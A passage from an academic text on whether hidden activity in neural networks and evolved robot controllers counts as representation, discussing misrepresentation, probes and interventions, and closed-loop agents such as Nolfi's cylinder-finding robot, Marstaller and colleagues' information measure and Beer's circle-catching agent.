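Suppose that we give the verb network the noun "bus". The number units come on, as they do for "rocks", the total is +6, and the network wrongly chooses a plural verb. The activation pattern is (1, 1, 0), but there are at least three ways to say what the number units stand for:

| Proposed content | Is the pattern correct for "bus"? | Where the mistake is |
|---|---|---|
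| The noun is plural | No | In the hidden pattern |
| The noun ends in "s" | Yes | In the output weights, which treat every such noun as plural |
| The noun is one of those that turn the units on | Yes, always | Nowhere in the hidden pattern |

The third option shows why error matters. If a pattern represents whatever causes it, it can never be wrong, and a description of what it represents is just a list of what activates it. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a set of alternatives such as "a plural noun, or 'bus', or 'lens'". Similarly, when toast sets off a smoke alarm, we call it a false alarm because the alarm is supposed to indicate fire, even though it responds to toast just as reliably.

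Poldrack's answer for artificial networks is that we know what they were trained to do. In a well-known example, a change too small for people to see makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. The classifier was trained to minimise classification errors, so activating "gibbon" for a panda is an error, even if things other than gibbons reliably activate it.

This works for output units but not for hidden units, which have no targets. The plural verb for "bus" is wrong under the training objective, but that doesn't settle whether the number units misrepresented the noun as plural or correctly indicated a final "s". Shea's account gives some reason to prefer "plural", because the correct verb depends on whether the noun is plural. A final "s" is useful only because nouns that end in "s" are usually plural.

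Testing more inputs can also help. If "children" turns the number units on and "bus" is a rare exception, "ends in 's'" is a poor description of what they indicate. If "children" leaves them off and every singular noun with a final "s" turns them on, that description is probably better. We can also try to repair the error by copying the number units from "rock" into the run for "bus", which lowers the total from +6 to −2 and gives the correct singular verb. This shows that the mistake passed through those units, but not which of the first two descriptions is right.

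Neuroscientists have had similar trouble with a brain region that responds strongly to faces. Poldrack recounts that Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues named it the fusiform face area in 1997. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues then found that it also responds when car experts see cars and when bird-watchers see birds, which suggested that it handles expert recognition in general. People are experts at recognizing faces, so whether something is a face and whether the viewer is an expert on it are normally correlated. Researchers can put both properties in one statistical model and estimate how much of the response each explains on its own, but this won't reveal a relevant property that they left out.

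### Poldrack's defence of artificial representations

Poldrack argues that the hidden patterns of deep image classifiers meet Ramsey's job description. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges and later layers to more complex ones, so the network breaks an image down in a way that matches how visible objects are made of parts. He thinks this match in structure makes the patterns more than receptors and explains why the networks can recognise objects.

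He also cites comparisons between networks and monkey brains. Early layers best predicted activity in early visual regions, and later layers in later regions. In another study, researchers used a network to design images that made particular neurons in the monkey's visual area V4 fire far more than any available natural image did. This is impressive evidence that the network and the brain respond to similar features, but it isn't enough by itself to meet Ramsey's objection, since he could ask whether the neurons are relays too.

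Poldrack's third line of evidence is decoupling, which means that a state can do its job without being in causal contact with what it represents. For example, researchers used light to stimulate cells in the visual cortex of mice, and the mice behaved as if they had seen something that wasn't there. Poldrack counts this as decoupling even though the stimulation came from outside. But the beta-cells also meet that standard, because some diabetes drugs make them release insulin when blood sugar has not risen. A stricter requirement, called standing in, is that the system itself maintains the state and uses it in place of missing input. Standing in is especially important in networks that control agents.

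His most ambitious claim is that any system that behaves intelligently must have representations. A photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey, so there are 256 to the power of about 1.5 million possible images of that size. No system could memorise the correct response to each. The networks he discusses need only tens of millions of parameters because their design suits the physical world, where neighbouring points tend to be related and large things are made of smaller ones.

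The argument against memorising is convincing. It shows that a capable network has to use regularities in the world, but whether a particular activation pattern represents one of them still has to be tested. Much of the match with the world that Poldrack describes is in the network's connections, such as units that each take input from a small patch of the image. This structure is the same for every image, so it doesn't represent anything about the current one.

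### Patterns without separate vehicles

Burnston doubts that the vehicles Shea's account requires are as separate as Shea supposes. On Burnston's reading, Shea assigns different contents to distinct parts or stages of a system and expects the causal steps between them to match the steps of an algorithm. Burnston calls this view algorithmic homuncularism. He objects that, in some brain regions, most cells respond to a mixture of task variables, so researchers can make sense of the activity only by analysing the whole population.

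One of his examples is a study by Valerio Mante and colleagues. Monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to report either the main direction of movement or the main colour, depending on a cue. Most of the recorded cells in the prefrontal cortex responded to some mixture of movement, colour, cue and choice. The researchers used the first 12 principal components to look for the directions in the population's activity that best matched each variable. Both movement and colour affected the activity whatever the cue, but only the one the cue made relevant pushed it towards a choice.

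To find out how this could happen, they trained a recurrent network on the same task. After training, the cue determined which of two paths the network's activity followed through activation space. A brief pulse of irrelevant information disturbed the activity, which then returned to where it had been on the path. A pulse of relevant information moved the activity further along the path. The same units therefore processed the information in both cases, and no separate group filtered out the irrelevant feature.

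Research on how monkeys choose between two rewards also casts doubt on separate stages. In one model, some cells represent the value of each option and others then compute the value of the chosen one. Laurence Hunt and colleagues found that the apparent signal for chosen value was accounted for by the second principal component of the population's electrical activity, which reflected how quickly that activity rose. Cells that seemed to represent the result of a comparison may simply have been part of a population that settled faster when the values were high. The component did not account for the signals for the values of particular options.

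Burnston doesn't conclude that there are no representations. He thinks we can distinguish vehicles by the different effects that task variables have on the population's activity, even when the same cells are involved in all of them. Shea believes his account can accommodate the results of Mante and colleagues.

For hidden layers, the objection counts against treating units as the vehicles, but not against treating directions as the vehicles. Two directions can be separate vehicles even if they involve all the same units, as in the networks where Lampinen and colleagues reversed one answer without affecting the other. The evidence against separate stages is harder to accommodate, though Hunt's result is a correlation and would be stronger evidence if changing the speed of the rise also changed the choice.

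### Criteria and tests

No single analysis can establish that an activation pattern is a representation, because the criteria ask for different things. Most of them can be tested in a trained network:

| Criterion | Analysis that would test it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern carries information about the property | A probe on new inputs, compared with random labels and an untrained network | The probe does no better than in the comparisons |
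| The network uses the information | Swapping only the part of the pattern that supposedly carries it | The output stays the same, or false hypotheses predict the changes equally well |
| The property is the one that matters for the task | Inputs that separate it from properties that usually accompany it, such as "children" and "bus" | The pattern follows the accompanying property |
| The pattern can be wrong | Finding misfires, then replacing the pattern with the correct one | Correcting the pattern doesn't correct the output |
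| The pattern is more than a relay | Checking whether one swap changes several different uses of the same information | The pattern only triggers one fixed response |
| It has parts that can be recombined | Exchanging one part in combinations that did not occur in training | The exchange disturbs the other parts or works only for familiar combinations |
| It is distinct from other representations | Changing the activity along one direction and measuring the effect on other properties | The properties can't be changed separately |
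| It can stand in for missing input | Removing the input and then changing the activity that remains | The activity disappears, or changing it has no effect on behaviour |

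## What changes when the network controls an agent

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose the network's inputs. Elman's network predicted the next word, but its prediction had no effect on which word came next. When a network controls a robot, its outputs move the robot, which changes what the sensors pick up. This arrangement, called a closed loop, complicates most ways of analysing hidden activity, because the activity now helps cause the things an analyst compares it with.

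### The closed loop

Four equations describe one turn of the loop:

| Quantity | Equation |
|---|---|
| Hidden activity | h(t) = f(h(t − 1), s(t)) |
| Action | a(t) = g(h(t)) |
| Environment | e(t + 1) = F(e(t), a(t)) |
| Sensor input | s(t + 1) = q(e(t + 1)) |

The functions f and g belong to the network, while F describes how the world responds to an action and q describes what the sensors pick up. The environment e includes the agent's own body and position, because the network can affect these only through the motors and detect them only through the sensors.

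A reactive agent's action depends only on its present sensor input, so h(t − 1) does not appear in the first equation. Its hidden activity can still affect later hidden activity, because the agent's action changes the environment, which changes the next sensor input. A network with no recurrent connections can therefore behave differently depending on what it did earlier.

The agent's behaviour also determines which inputs it receives, and this complicates some standard checks. Suppose a trained robot approaches cylinders while an untrained one spins on the spot. A probe for "cylinder nearby" may do better on the trained network just because that robot spends more time close to cylinders, where its sensors work best. Lesions have a similar problem. If removing a unit stops the robot from approaching cylinders, every other unit that responds to cylinders becomes inactive too, even if it never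 received any activity from the removed unit.

One remedy is to record a sequence of sensor inputs and play it to both networks. This makes their inputs identical, but the networks' outputs no longer affect their later inputs, and the recording will contain situations that the untrained robot would never have got into.

### A unit that turns the agent left

Hidden activity can also correlate with something in the world merely because it drives movement. Imagine a robot that starts each trial with its back to a lamp and has no light sensor. One hidden unit comes on at random in half of the trials. If it is on, the robot makes a quarter-turn to the left, and if it is off, a quarter-turn to the right:

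| Unit | Lamp before the turn | Movement | Lamp after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Behind | Left | On the left |
| Off | Behind | Right | On the right |

The unit doesn't detect the lamp, and nothing in this robot could. It only turns the robot left, which puts the lamp on the robot's left, so after the turn the unit's activity perfectly predicts which side the lamp is on. A probe would pass the test on held-out trials, and probes trained on shuffled labels would fail, as they should.

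Even changing the unit's activity could mislead us. If we force the unit on, the lamp ends up on the left, so the correlation remains. This can happen in a closed loop because changing a hidden unit can change the input it is supposed to represent, which is impossible in a network that only classifies inputs.

We can separate the two directions of influence by breaking the loop at the motors. We hold the robot still and move the lamp. A unit's activation will change with the lamp's position if the unit detects the lamp, but not if it only turns the robot.

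The timing of the correlation is also informative, since the unit's activity in this example does not correlate with the lamp until the robot has turned. In a real robot both influences may operate at once. A unit that responds to an object on the left and turns the robot towards it will reduce the correlation that its response created.

### Memory in the body and the surroundings

An agent can also store information outside its network. Suppose a robot sees a brief flash on its left or right, drives down a dark corridor, and must then turn towards the side where the flash was. A reactive robot, which has no internal memory, can do this by veering towards the flash, driving on until it meets the wall on that side, and then following the wall round the corner. During the delay, the robot's position records which side the flash was on.

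The hidden units of this robot respond to the wall, so an analyst who recorded them in the corridor could decode the side of the flash. But this activity is not a memory of the flash, because if we picked up the robot and put it down beside the opposite wall, it would turn the wrong way, whatever its hidden activity had been before.

Pfeifer and Scheier (1998), in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*, give several examples in which the body produces behavior that an observer might attribute to the nervous system. When an insect lifts one leg, the load on all the others changes immediately, so the legs can influence one another through the ground as well as through nerves. The passive walker, invented by the engineer Tad McGeer, is a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a gentle slope without motors or a controller. Its gait looks human enough that an observer might well suppose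 it contains a representation of walking.

The other example is a group of small robots that turn away from anything their side sensors detect. Placed among scattered polystyrene cubes, they gather the cubes into clusters in about 20 minutes. A robot that meets a cube head-on doesn't sense it and pushes it along until another cube at the side makes the robot turn away. When the sensors are moved to the front, robots with the same network mostly avoid the cubes. Nothing in the network stands for a cluster, and interpreting its activity requires knowing where the sensors are.

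### Nolfi's wall-and-cylinder robot

The best-known demonstration that movement can replace internal processing is an experiment by the roboticist Stefano Nolfi, first published in 1996. He used the Khepera, a round robot about 5 cm across whose infrared sensors detect objects within about 5 cm. The robot had to find a small cylinder in a walled arena and stay near it, so it seemed to need a way to tell cylinders from walls.

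Nolfi first tested whether a network could learn to distinguish the cylinder from a wall using fixed inputs. According to Pfeifer and Scheier, he placed the robot in front of each object at 180 orientations and 20 distances and recorded six sensors. He then trained networks with back-propagation to output 1 for the cylinder and 0 for a wall. Networks without hidden units classified 22% of the patterns correctly, and networks with hidden units averaged 35%. Networks with eight hidden units did no better than those with four.

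Guessing between two options would be right about half the time, so Nolfi presumably used a stricter standard for correct answers when calculating these percentages, which Pfeifer and Scheier don't explain. Many of the failures occurred because the sensors picked up little or nothing when the object was more than 32 mm away or more than 120 degrees to one side. The networks also failed at some positions very close to the objects, where walls and cylinders produce overlapping sensor patterns, so the hidden units don't receive the information needed to distinguish them.

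Nolfi then used an evolutionary search to find networks that could control the robot. The search started from 100 networks with random weights. Each network controlled a robot, simulated using the recorded sensor data, for five periods of 500 actions. It scored a point for every step the robot spent within 8 cm of the cylinder. The next generation consisted of five randomly altered copies of each of the 20 best networks. After 100 generations, Nolfi transferred the evolved networks to the physical robot.

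The evolved robots stayed near the cylinder, and the networks without hidden units did best on average. In *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System*, Nolfi describes what the robots did in terms of four rules:

1. If no sensor at the front is active, move forward.
2. If the front sensors are active, move back.
3. If the sensors on the right are active, turn left.
4. If the sensors on the left are active, turn right.

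The robot behaves differently near walls and cylinders because of what happens after each action, although none of the rules refers to either object. Near a wall, a left turn leads to a sensor pattern that produces another left turn, until the robot faces away and drives off. Near a cylinder, a left turn leads to a pattern that produces a right turn, which leads to another left turn, so the robot keeps wobbling beside the cylinder. This wobbling is an attractor like those in recurrent networks, but the loop that produces it runs through the arena. It also depends on the exact strength of each response, because small differences in how sharply the robot turns build up over many steps.

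*Evolving Emergent Behaviours*, also by Nolfi, emphasises that the evolved robots don't solve the task by discriminating between the two objects. The comparison with the fixed-input networks is therefore less direct than it first appears, because those networks had to name the object from every position, while the robot only had to end up near the cylinder. Movement made the difficult classification unnecessary rather than easy. Pfeifer and Scheier report that a typical evolved robot stayed within a small range of angles and distances from the cylinder, including some positions where the fixed-input networks had failed.

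Pfeifer and Scheier connect this to a distinction drawn by Andy Clark and Chris Thornton. In some problems the regularity is visible in the raw inputs, while in others, such as exclusive-or, it appears only after the inputs are recoded. In the networks of 1986, the hidden layer did this recoding. A mobile agent can instead move so that the regularity is already visible in its sensor inputs. For example, Randall Beer's simulated agent, which catches falling circles and avoids diamonds, scans each object from side to side before catching or avoiding it.

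The success of networks without hidden units could be partly due to the search. Nolfi pointed out that every hidden unit adds weights, so evolution has more possibilities to explore and may take longer to find a good one. In a later version of the task, Slušný, Vidnerová and Neruda (2007), in *Behavior Emergence in Autonomous Robot Control*, compared networks that all had hidden units. Over ten runs of evolution, with a maximum possible score of 2,500, the averages were:

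| Network | 5 hidden units | 10 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Without recurrent connections | 2,326 | 2,331 |
| Elman's recurrent type | 2,251 | 2,028 |

The best recurrent networks performed almost as well as the best of the other networks, and Slušný and colleagues thought that several runs had got stuck. So the results don't show that memory is harmful, though the task clearly doesn't require it.

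An analyst could still find what looks like a "cylinder" code in one of these hidden layers. The robot approaches cylinders from a narrow range of angles and passes walls at others, so a probe trained on recordings of its normal behaviour could distinguish the two by angle alone. To check whether it does, we would have to test the probe with the robot placed at positions it doesn't normally reach.

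### Standing in for what the sensors do not convey

Results like Nolfi's encouraged a more general doubt about representation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) for robots whose simple behaviours are connected directly to the world, with no central model of it. Keijzer (2002), in *Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition*, describes the two usual replies. One is that the critics were attacking complete internal models of the world, which are only one kind of representation. The other is that their examples mostly concern simple motor skills, and that thought, language and memory are different.

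In a 1994 reply, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called a problem representation-hungry if an agent can't solve it by responding to what is in front of it. Some of these problems involve things that are absent or merely possible, such as last week's meal or tomorrow's weather. Others depend on properties with no simple physical signature, such as being valuable. Returning to where food used to be is probably representation-hungry, unlike avoiding a wall.

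The philosopher John Haugeland's criterion for representation suits problems that involve absent things. On his account, a representation guides behaviour by standing in for something in the environment that the agent's senses don't currently reflect. He also required that a representation be capable of being wrong. For example, a memory that the food is on the left becomes wrong when someone moves the food, but it still guides the agent.

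Keijzer's example of standing in is a robot, built by Christopher Longuet-Higgins, that drives around on a table. When it reaches the edge it rings a bell so that someone can rescue it, but it has no sensor for edges. Its main wheels drive two small wheels that move a piece of sandpaper under the robot. The sandpaper has the same shape as the table, so the small wheels' position on it matches the robot's position on the table. A ridge marks the edge, and the bell rings when a small wheel hits the ridge.

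The position of the small wheels correlates with the robot's place on the table only because the robot's own movement drives both. In this it resembles the unit that turned the robot left, except that the bell depends on the wheels' position. If we lift the robot and put it down elsewhere, the sandpaper will misrepresent where the robot is and the bell will ring in the wrong place. A correlation that comes from movement can therefore support a representation, provided that something later uses it.

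The same would be true of the unit in the lamp example if it stayed on after the turn and the network later used it to turn the robot back towards the lamp. The unit would then carry information about where the lamp is, although it would record only what the robot did. Nolfi discusses such agents in *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents* (2002). Their internal states store what they did earlier, and can therefore indirectly carry information about the environment. He places them among the many different cases between purely reactive and purely representational agents.

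For example, one of Nolfi's later robots, made with Onofrio Gigliotta, drove laps of a small maze in which a black disk was present for a limited time. Whenever the robot returned to where the disk had been, it had to switch on an output unit. It had two internal neurons whose activity changed slowly. After a few laps, their activity settled into a repeating cycle in which different values corresponded to different places in the maze.

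A neuron's activity can indicate how far a robot has travelled because it keeps moving towards a value set by the current sensor input without reaching it. For example, suppose the activity is 0 when the robot enters a corridor and closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1 at each step. It is 0.41 after five steps, 0.65 after ten and 0.88 after twenty, even if the sensor input stays constant. If the robot moves 1 cm per step, an activity of 0.65 corresponds to 10 cm travelled. At twice the speed, the same activity would correspond to 20 cm.

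The neurons therefore track place only for a robot that moves in the usual way. Nolfi calls this a spatial representation, which seems fair if the output unit relies on it. One could test this directly by changing the two neurons partway round a lap and seeing whether the robot signals the disk's location in the wrong place.

Keijzer has a stricter view. He thinks cognitive science needs representation to explain how an agent can guide its behaviour when its sensors provide too little information, and that only an internal model makes this possible. A state that merely varies with the world doesn't qualify as a representation. He also argues that the internal states of embodied agents differ so much from traditional representations that they need another name. The sandpaper meets his standard easily. The two neurons are a borderline case, because they keep track of the robot's progress but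 can't predict anything.

### A measure of what goes beyond the sensors

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, quantify how much an agent's internal states stand in for its environment. They define representation as the information about relevant features of the environment that an agent's internal states contain but its sensors do not. A camera's internal state contains information about a scene, but all of it is also in the light sensor, so by this definition the camera represents nothing.

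The measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. Let E be the state of the environment, S the state of the sensors and M the internal state of the agent. The measure, R, can be written as

R = H(E|S) − H(E|S, M)

The first term is how uncertain we are about the environment if we know only the sensor states. The second is how uncertain we still are if we also know the internal state. R is how much uncertainty the internal state removes.

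To see how it behaves, suppose that a lamp is equally likely to be in the east or the west, so E is worth 1 bit, and that the agent has one internal unit. In the first case, the sensor shows where the lamp is and the unit copies the sensor. In another, the lamp is off and the sensor is blank, but the unit remembers where the lamp was. The last case is an exclusive-or, in which the unit is an independent random bit and the sensor is on if exactly one of E and M is 1:

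| Case | H(E given S) | H(E given S and M) | R | Information about E in M alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Remembered bit, blank sensor | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Sensor is the exclusive-or of E and M | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The first two results are what the definition is meant to give. The exclusive-or is more troubling, and it is not an artificial case for an agent that moves. Suppose the unit decides at random whether the robot faces north or south, and the sensor reports only whether the lamp is on the robot's left or right:

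| Lamp | Robot faces | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| West | North | Left |
| East | North | Right |
| West | South | Right |
| East | South | Left |

Neither "left" nor the robot's heading alone shows where the lamp is, but together they determine its position, so R is 1 bit. However, the unit was set without regard to the lamp and carries no information about it by itself. It would be more natural to say that the unit codes the robot's heading, and that the network could compute the lamp's position by combining the heading with "left". R does not show whether any part of the network combines them.

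The unit that turned the robot left also scores a full bit on R after the turn, because the unit predicts which side the lamp is on and that robot had no light sensor. Like a probe, R measures whether information is available, not whether the network uses it.

R can also be too low. If an agent remembers the lamp's position and relies on that memory while the lamp is in plain view, R is 0 as long as the sensors contain the same information. The memory raises R only when the sensors no longer provide that information.

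Marstaller and colleagues follow Haugeland in saying that representations can misrepresent. R captures misrepresentation only as an average. With blank sensors, a memory that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 10% of the time both have an R of 0.53 bits, because we can read the second in reverse. To say which memory is mistaken, we need to know how the agent uses it.

### Catching small blocks

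To test the measure, Marstaller and colleagues evolved agents to catch falling blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. The agent moved along the bottom row of a 20 × 20 grid whose left and right edges were joined. It could stay still or move one square to either side. One block fell at a time, moving down and sideways by one square per step.

The agent had four upward-looking sensors with a two-square gap in the middle, so only three of the eight possible sensor patterns identified the block's size. No single pattern could show which way the block was moving, so the agent had to compare patterns from at least two moments. Marstaller and colleagues say the task can't be done without memory. The task is therefore representation-hungry in a way that Nolfi's was not.

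The experiment used two kinds of evolved network, each with four sensor nodes, ten hidden nodes and two output nodes. One was a neural network with hidden activity between −1 and 1, in which evolution could change the connections as well as the weights. The other was a Markov brain, whose nodes are either on or off and are connected by logic gates. Each gate reads up to four nodes and uses a table to determine the states of up to four nodes, so a single gate can compute any rule for those inputs, including exclusive-or.

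For each kind, evolution ran 200 times, with 100 networks per generation and 10,000 generations per run. Fitness was the share of correct decisions over all 80 combinations of starting position, block size and direction. At the end, R was calculated for the ancestors of the best network in each run.

Both fitness and R increased on average in both kinds of network, but the Markov networks did better. Eighteen of the 200 runs produced a perfect Markov network, while the best neural networks got 77 of 80 decisions right. At the end of evolution, the correlation between R and fitness across runs was:

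| Network | Rank correlation of R with fitness | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Markov networks | 0.55 | Yes |
| Neural networks | −0.10 | No (P = 0.15) |

As the Markov networks evolved, their actions became harder to predict from the sensor input one step earlier, which is further evidence that they came to rely on internal states. In both kinds of network, the internal state carried more information about the environment two steps earlier than about the environment one step earlier or at present. This fits the task, since it takes at least two steps to see which way the block is moving.

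### What the correlation can support

Marstaller and colleagues conclude that R measures representations that the agents evolved because they were useful. This is plausible for the Markov networks. But R did not correlate with success in the neural networks, which is a problem for the claim that it should predict success in any cognitive system. They speculate that neural networks have more difficulty forming memories because each hidden unit can compute only a sigmoid of a weighted sum, which works much like a logical "and".

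This could explain why the neural networks had a lower R, but it is less clear why the better networks did not have a higher R than the worse ones. Even a network with a poor memory should benefit from a slightly better one. In an earlier experiment with neural networks with fixed connections, R stayed about the same while fitness rose, which also suggests that networks can improve at this task in ways that R does not measure.

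The way they measured hidden activity may be part of the reason. To calculate R, they turned every value below zero into 0 and every other value into 1. If a hidden unit is at 0.2 for blocks moving left and 0.8 for blocks moving right while the sensors are blank, it distinguishes the two directions perfectly, and its true R is 1 bit. But both values become 1, so the measured R is 0. Some of the bands in Berkeley's logic network would merge in the same way.

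Marstaller and colleagues argue that the cut doesn't bias R, because the correction terms for dividing up a continuous range cancel out. But the terms cancel exactly only as the divisions become very fine, and the cut makes just two. Merging values can remove information about the environment but can't add any, so the cut can only lower R for the neural networks. The Markov networks lose nothing, because their nodes are already on or off. A fairer comparison would repeat the calculation with more divisions.

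R also depends on which features of the environment the analyst includes. The grid and the block can be in 1,600 different states, which Marstaller and colleagues reduced to four yes-or-no features:

| Feature | Can the agent's movement change it? |
|---|---|
| Whether any sensor is active | Yes |
| Whether the block is to the left or right of the agent | Yes |
| Whether the block is large or small | No |
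| Whether the block is moving left or right | No |

They acknowledge that their choice of features reflects their own idea of what matters and probably misses some information. For instance, none of the features measures how far the block still has to fall, so a network that tracked this distance would get no credit for it. The first feature adds nothing to R at any one moment because the sensors already determine its value.

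The second feature is open to the same objection as the unit that turned the robot left. If the agent moves left, the block is more likely to end up on its right, so activity that drives the movement will correlate with the block's position. The risk is greater because Marstaller and colleagues count the two output nodes as part of the internal state. An agent can't change the size or direction of a block, so R for those two features is better evidence of memory. The exclusive-or problem still applies to them, because a unit that records only the agent's own movement can help reveal the block's direction when combined with the sensors.

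Including the outputs also makes the correlation with fitness less surprising. An agent that reliably catches small blocks and avoids large ones has to move differently for the two sizes, often when its current sensor pattern could come from either. Its outputs then carry information about size that the sensors don't, which raises R. Some of the correlation may therefore only reflect that successful agents behave correctly. Calculating R from the hidden nodes alone would reduce this problem, though it would partly remain for hidden nodes that drive the outputs.

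The comparison with random networks could also be stricter. Marstaller and colleagues measured R in 100,000 random networks of each kind, but they seeded each one with only four gates. The evolved networks may have had many more, because mutations tended to lengthen genomes over time. A network with more gates can pass through more internal patterns, which might in itself raise R. Measuring R in random networks with as many gates as the evolved ones would show how much of it comes from size alone.

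The most convincing test would combine R with an intervention. We could use R to find a moment when the sensor inputs fit either direction but the hidden nodes indicate that the block is moving left, then replace the relevant part of the hidden pattern with the corresponding part from a trial with a block moving right. If that part of the pattern represents the direction, the agent should head for where a block moving right would land. The effect may be brief, because the agent can correct its course once the next few sensor inputs show the true direction. We would therefore have to look at its first few moves after the swap as well as whether it catches the block.

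## Evolved agents: Beer's object catcher and Mirolli's reply

Marstaller and colleagues looked for representation by calculating a single number for each of hundreds of evolved networks. Earlier, in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Randall Beer studied one evolved agent, which catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds, and traced its behaviour down to individual connections. He concluded that the idea of representation added little to the explanation. In a later reply, Mirolli kept Beer's general method but changed the task, and found hidden states that did seem to represent something.

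### The agent and its network

The agent slides left and right along a line while objects fall towards it, one at a time. Its body is a circle 30 units across. Its "eye" is a set of seven rays that fan out over 30 degrees, and each ray gives a stronger input when the object it hits is closer. The objects are circles 30 units wide and diamonds with sides of 30 units, which makes the diamonds about 42 units wide from corner to corner.

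Seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which are the network's hidden units. The interneurons also connect to one another and to themselves, and they feed two motor neurons that push the agent in opposite directions. The left half of the network is a mirror image of the right.

The network is a continuous-time recurrent network. Elman's networks updated their activity in steps, but here the state of each neuron changes smoothly:

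τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

In this equation, sᵢ is the state of neuron i, wⱼᵢ is the weight from neuron j to neuron i, θⱼ is a bias and σ is the logistic function. Iᵢ is the input from a ray, and gⱼ is a gain, which is 1 for all neurons except the sensory ones. The right-hand side is the gap between the neuron's current state and the state its inputs push it towards. The time constant τᵢ determines how slowly the neuron closes that gap.

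This slowness matters because it can delay an agent's change of direction. Suppose a neuron with a time constant of 10 and no connections from other neurons has a state of 0.8 when its input suddenly changes to −1. Its state takes about 5.9 units of time to fall below zero. If the sign of that state determined which way an agent moved, the agent would keep going in the old direction until then. With a time constant of 1, it would turn round after about 0.6 units. Beer calls this effect neuronal inertia.

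An evolutionary search set the weights, biases, time constants and gain. Each network was scored over 24 trials on how close the agent was to circles, and how far it was from diamonds, when the object came level with it. Seven of 14 evolutionary runs produced agents that scored above 90%. The best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials and averaged 97.08% on 10,000 trials with random starting positions. Most of its failures came from a few narrow ranges of starting position. For example, it always wrongly catches a diamond that starts exactly overhead, because nothing breaks the left-right symmetry.

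### Scanning and width

The agent first centres the object, whatever its shape, and then scans it from side to side. With a circle, the swings get smaller until the agent is directly underneath. With a diamond, the agent starts similarly, but instead of reversing direction a second time, it pauses and then moves further away.

Scanning probably helps because seven rays give a very coarse picture. Early in the fall, the two shapes produce such similar readings that they would be hard to tell apart using the readings from a single moment. Movement lets the small differences add up over time.

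Beer also held objects still at various heights to see how the agent would respond:

| Height above the agent | Circle | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 175–200 | Centres it | Centres it |
| 100–150 | Scans it | Scans it faster |
| 75 | Centres it | Avoids it |
| 50 | Avoids it | Centres it |

At a height of 50, both responses are wrong. This doesn't matter in a normal trial, because by then the agent is already under the circle or well away from the diamond. But it means that the correct behaviour depends on the object falling at the usual speed, so the network doesn't follow the rule "approach circles, avoid diamonds" on its own.

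The agent is not really sensitive to roundness either. The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so the shapes differ only at the diamond's corners, three of which the agent can see. In tests with every combination of these three corners, the left or right corner alone was enough to make the agent avoid the object. The corner pointing down at the agent made very little difference. This suggested that the agent was responding to width, so Beer varied the width of lines, wedges, ellipses and several other shapes. For every shape, the agent switched from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33.

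Oddly, the agent also caught many objects about 40 units wide, only slightly narrower than the diamonds it was supposed to avoid. It had not encountered objects of that width during evolution.

To find out when the agent made its choice, Beer changed the object's shape partway through the fall, since a change made after the decision would not alter the outcome. The agent seemed to become committed and uncommitted several times during one trial, rather than deciding at a single moment. Its choice became stable only when the agent had nearly finished carrying it out.

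### Three levels of analysis

At the first level, Beer treated the network, the body and the object as one system with 16 variables: the states of the 14 neurons and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. He could not plot all 16 at once, so he plotted the object's position against the output of one interneuron.

The paths for the 24 trials formed two bundles, one for objects that started on the left and one for those that started on the right. The bundles crossed each time the agent scanned. With a circle, they crossed three times and then merged at the midline, which means the agent caught the circle. With wider objects the crossings came earlier, and with a normal diamond the bundles crossed only twice before separating for good.

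This explains the oddity, because at a width of about 40 the bundles merge where they would otherwise have crossed for the third time. It also implies that still wider objects should make them merge at the second crossing and then at the first. The agent should therefore catch some objects that are even wider than the diamonds it avoids. Beer tested this with diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both of the predicted ranges:

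| Where the bundles merge | Width of the objects caught |
|---|---|
| Fourth crossing | Up to about 33 |
| Third crossing | Around 40 |
| Second crossing | About 48 to 54 |
| First crossing | From about 59, increasing slowly |

The prediction is impressive evidence for the analysis, since nobody would have expected these errors from watching the agent catch circles and avoid diamonds.

The second level explains why the bundles have this shape. If the object stayed in one position, the sensor input would be constant and the network would settle at a fixed point, giving the agent a steady velocity. Beer mapped this velocity for every position of the object. The agent moves towards the object in some regions of the map, moves away in others, and stops in a central region.

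In a real trial, the object never stays in one place long enough for the agent's velocity to catch up with the map. This lag produces the scanning. The agent overshoots the midline because its neurons are still responding to earlier input, then turns back as its velocity approaches the value given by the map. When the interneurons had shorter time constants, the agent became much worse at distinguishing the shapes.

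An object's width changes the map because the rays spread out with height, so a wider object covers the same rays from higher up. For diamonds, the height of the top of the stopping region is proportional to width, so it is 41% higher for a normal diamond than for one as narrow as the circle. The regions that push the agent away also grow and reach higher, and they turn the agent away from a normal diamond before it can come to rest underneath.

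The third level explains the map in terms of neurons. The sensors both excite and inhibit the four main interneurons. When the middle five sensors or all seven are active, inhibition outweighs excitation, so all four interneurons are off and the agent stops. The fifth interneuron is usually off. Removing it reduced the agent's score on circles from 95.08% to 88.77% and hardly affected its score on diamonds.

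Most of the time, only one of the four interneurons is strongly active. Interneuron 9 drives the scans from left to right, and inhibition from the sensors normally switches it off once the object is far enough to the other side. But on the last scan before a catch, interneuron 12 becomes active early and inhibits interneuron 9, which stops the movement.

Beer tested this explanation with a lesion that removed only the connection from interneuron 12 to interneuron 9, and only when the object entered the stopping region on the last scan. As he expected, interneuron 9 stayed on for longer and carried the agent past the circle. The agent then avoided the circle with a movement very much like its usual response to a diamond, one scan later than normal.

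Here everything was normal until the critical moment, whereas a permanent lesion could have changed the agent's movements and sensor inputs from the start of the trial.

### Beer's case against representation

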